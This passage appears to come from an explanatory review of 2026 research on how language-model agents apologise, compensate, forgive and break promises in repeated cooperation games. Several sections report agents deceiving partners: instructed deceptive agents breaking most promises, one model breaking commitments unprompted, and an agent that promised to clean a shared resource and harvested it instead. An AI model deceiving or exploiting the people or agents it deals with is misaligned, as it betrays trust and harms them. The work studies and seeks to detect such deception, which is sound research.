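An agent can also make amends without words. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied Gemini agents in a game where each player chooses how much to produce and high total output hurts everyone. In the equations they fitted to the agents' choices and written reasoning, an agent's concern for the others' payoffs drops to almost nothing as soon as the others produce more than their cooperative share, and its tendency to punish weakens when they cut back. But the sample prompt they print, from a related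 game, includes an instruction to punish exploitation, so agents in such experiments may retaliate because they were told to.

### Which defections the models apologise for

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) extended Pal and colleagues' method to apologies. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each only against a copy of itself. After being told how the last round had gone, each agent decided whether to apologise, in up to 30 words, and picked a reason from a list of six. Each then saw the other's message and reason and chose its next move. In 7,680 of the 8,640 records, the researchers also gave the agents an invented earlier round, including who had apologised in it.

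GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. When the prompt included an earlier round, they apologised 95 and 97 percentage points more often, respectively, after exploiting the partner than after being exploited. For Claude the gap was only 14 points. Mistral apologised slightly more often after being exploited. When the prompt included no earlier round, Mistral apologised every time, whether it had exploited the partner or been exploited.

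An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini is therefore good evidence that the agent defected, which its partner already knew. It doesn't show whether the defection was deliberate, because the researchers had made it up. Mistral's apologies don't identify the offender. In two of the exchanges that Ufeoshi and colleagues print, Mistral sent the same message, once after exploiting its partner and once after its partner had exploited it: "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation."

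### What they did next

These are the shares of agents that cooperated in the next round after one of them had apologised in words alone:

| Model | Apologiser, after exploiting the partner | Partner | Apologiser, after mutual defection | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

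GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising, but their victims often did not. After mutual defection, both players almost always cooperated. Mistral, by contrast, cooperated 49 per cent of the time after mutual defection if it had apologised and 94 per cent if it hadn't. After being exploited, it apologised and then usually retaliated.

After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated 73 per cent of the time when it had apologised and 41 per cent when it hadn't. Its victims cooperated 76 and 46 per cent of the time. These figures don't show that the apologies caused the difference, because Claude's tendency to apologise depended on the history given in the prompt. It apologised in about 70 per cent of these cases if the prompt said that both agents had apologised in the earlier round, and in 23 per cent if it said that only Claude had. Both agents saw that history, which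 may have made them more cooperative with or without a new apology. The researchers could settle this by assigning apologies at random. Pairing different models would also help, since Mistral's low rate of reconciliation could be due to weak apologies or to unforgiving victims, and the two can't be separated in these data.

The reasons agents chose poorly predicted what followed. After exploiting a partner, agents of all four models chose "repair trust" as their reason. Both agents cooperated next about 74 per cent of the time when Claude chose it, and about 23 per cent of the time when Mistral did.

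Some defections after a promise to cooperate look more like misunderstandings than lies. In these games, "Option B" was cooperation and "Option A" was defection. Claude sometimes proposed that both players choose Option A in order to cooperate and lower their penalties, when doing so would have raised them. An agent that then defects has kept its word but misread the game. The agent made the move it intended, so this isn't an execution error, but it isn't ill will either.

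### Offering compensation

In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. Only agents that had defected ever did so. An exploited agent had 10 penalty points and the exploiter none, so a transfer of 5 made them equal. The results after one agent had exploited the other were:

| Model | Apologies with a transfer | Average transfer | Both cooperated after a transfer | Both cooperated after words alone |
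|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | only one case |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | no cases |

Gemini gives the clearest comparison because it cooperated after all 30 of its apologies, so only its victims' choices varied. They cooperated whenever it had made a transfer and usually defected when it hadn't. After words alone, they cooperated 18 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in the first experiment, where transfers were impossible. Victims may have held it against offenders that they could have paid but didn't, much as people in the quiz game punished offenders who could have written to them but stayed silent. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because most agents in the first had also seen an earlier round.

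Compensation had no such effect for Mistral, whose victims retaliated 29 times out of 30. Claude's pairs cooperated less often after a transfer than without one, though with so few trials this could be chance. The agents chose whether to pay, so these figures can't show what effect a transfer has.

They are also a weak test of the theory that a sacrifice makes an apology believable, because the agents sacrificed nothing real. The transferred points only changed the numbers the agents saw before their next move, and the experiment ended after that move.

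### Messages when moves go wrong

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube included real accidents, which Ufeoshi and colleagues' agents never had. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents played 30 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, and the software reversed one move in ten. The prompt included a warning that either player might occasionally take an unintended action, but not the rate. All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small model, with one of three sets of instructions. Neutral agents were told to pursue their own payoff, benevolent ones not to deceive or exploit anyone, and deceptive ones to mislead for their own benefit. In half of the games, agents could send each other a sentence every round.

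Neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection only 9 per cent of the time without messages, and still only 22 per cent of the time with them. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In one game without messages, the two agents retaliated out of step with each other until both defected permanently. In a game with messages, one agent wrote that it was defecting that round but hoped they could both cooperate afterwards, and they did.

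Neutral agents broke 1.1 per cent of their promises to cooperate and deceptive agents broke 84 per cent. With these rates, the formula for the odds of an accident gives about a 91 per cent chance that a neutral agent's defection after such a promise was accidental, and a 2 per cent chance for a deceptive agent's. The recorded intentions match the second figure, since only 25 of 1,261 such defections by deceptive agents were accidents. A partner who thought the two types equally common would put the chance at 13 per cent after the first broken promise, so messages help only once a player has some idea which type it is dealing with.

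The 84 per cent figure measures how well the model followed an instruction to deceive, not how likely it is to do so unprompted. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Lie* that the likelihood of unprompted deception depends heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its commitments in one game and 62 per cent in another.

Lying did not benefit the liar in the two-player game, because a victim could stop cooperating with it. Lying benefited the liar greatly in a four-player game in which agents either harvested a shared resource or did the cleaning that kept it productive. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones averaged 7.13 points a round when the agents could send messages and 3.76 when they couldn't. It often promised to clean and then harvested instead, and the others could not stop cleaning without also harming one another.

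Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in deceptive agents' private reasoning to tell planned betrayals from accidents, and it did no better than chance. A classifier that used the model's activations separated the two perfectly, though the test included only 25 accidents. Written plans can be more revealing than that reasoning was, since in Shi and colleagues' games most agents that broke a commitment had already described the breach in a private plan.

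### When a feud hides the evidence

Messages matter partly because moves reveal little once both players keep defecting. In their study of written reasoning, Tirapongprasert and colleagues had another small model, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, play against five fixed strategies and tracked its guess about which one it faced. As mutual defections accumulated against tit-for-tat, the model increasingly guessed that its partner always defects, so it kept defecting. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds against tit-for-tat where its final guess was wrong, it had guessed correctly earlier in its reasoning.

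Some of these mistakes were hard to avoid. The prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and if both players defected in all of them, tit-for-tat looks the same as a player who always defects. The model could have told them apart only by cooperating once. In the simulations, two agents that inferred hidden intentions became trapped in much the same way, but their errors came from accidents, which did not occur in this game.

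### Steering a model towards forgiveness

A model prompted to be forgiving may simply use forgiving language. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tried to change the disposition itself by altering the model's activations. They recorded the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B, another small model, while it gave forgiving and unforgiving answers to the same questions, and took the average difference as a "forgiveness" direction. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model played. In some scenarios, a partner had earlier kept all the money entrusted to it and had either apologised or not.

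Another language model rated the answers as more forgiving in every game as steering grew stronger. But in the trust games, the steered model entrusted less money to its partner. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Its choices also became less forgiving in a game where it could pay to punish the partner.

Sun and Zhang conclude that how forgiving a model sounds can differ from how forgivingly it acts. The trust game is not a clean test of this, because the unsteered model often justified larger investments by the profit it might make, which doesn't require forgiveness. A forgiving but sensible player might also invest only a little at first after a betrayal. The punishment game is better evidence, since a player who pays to hurt a past offender gains nothing from it.
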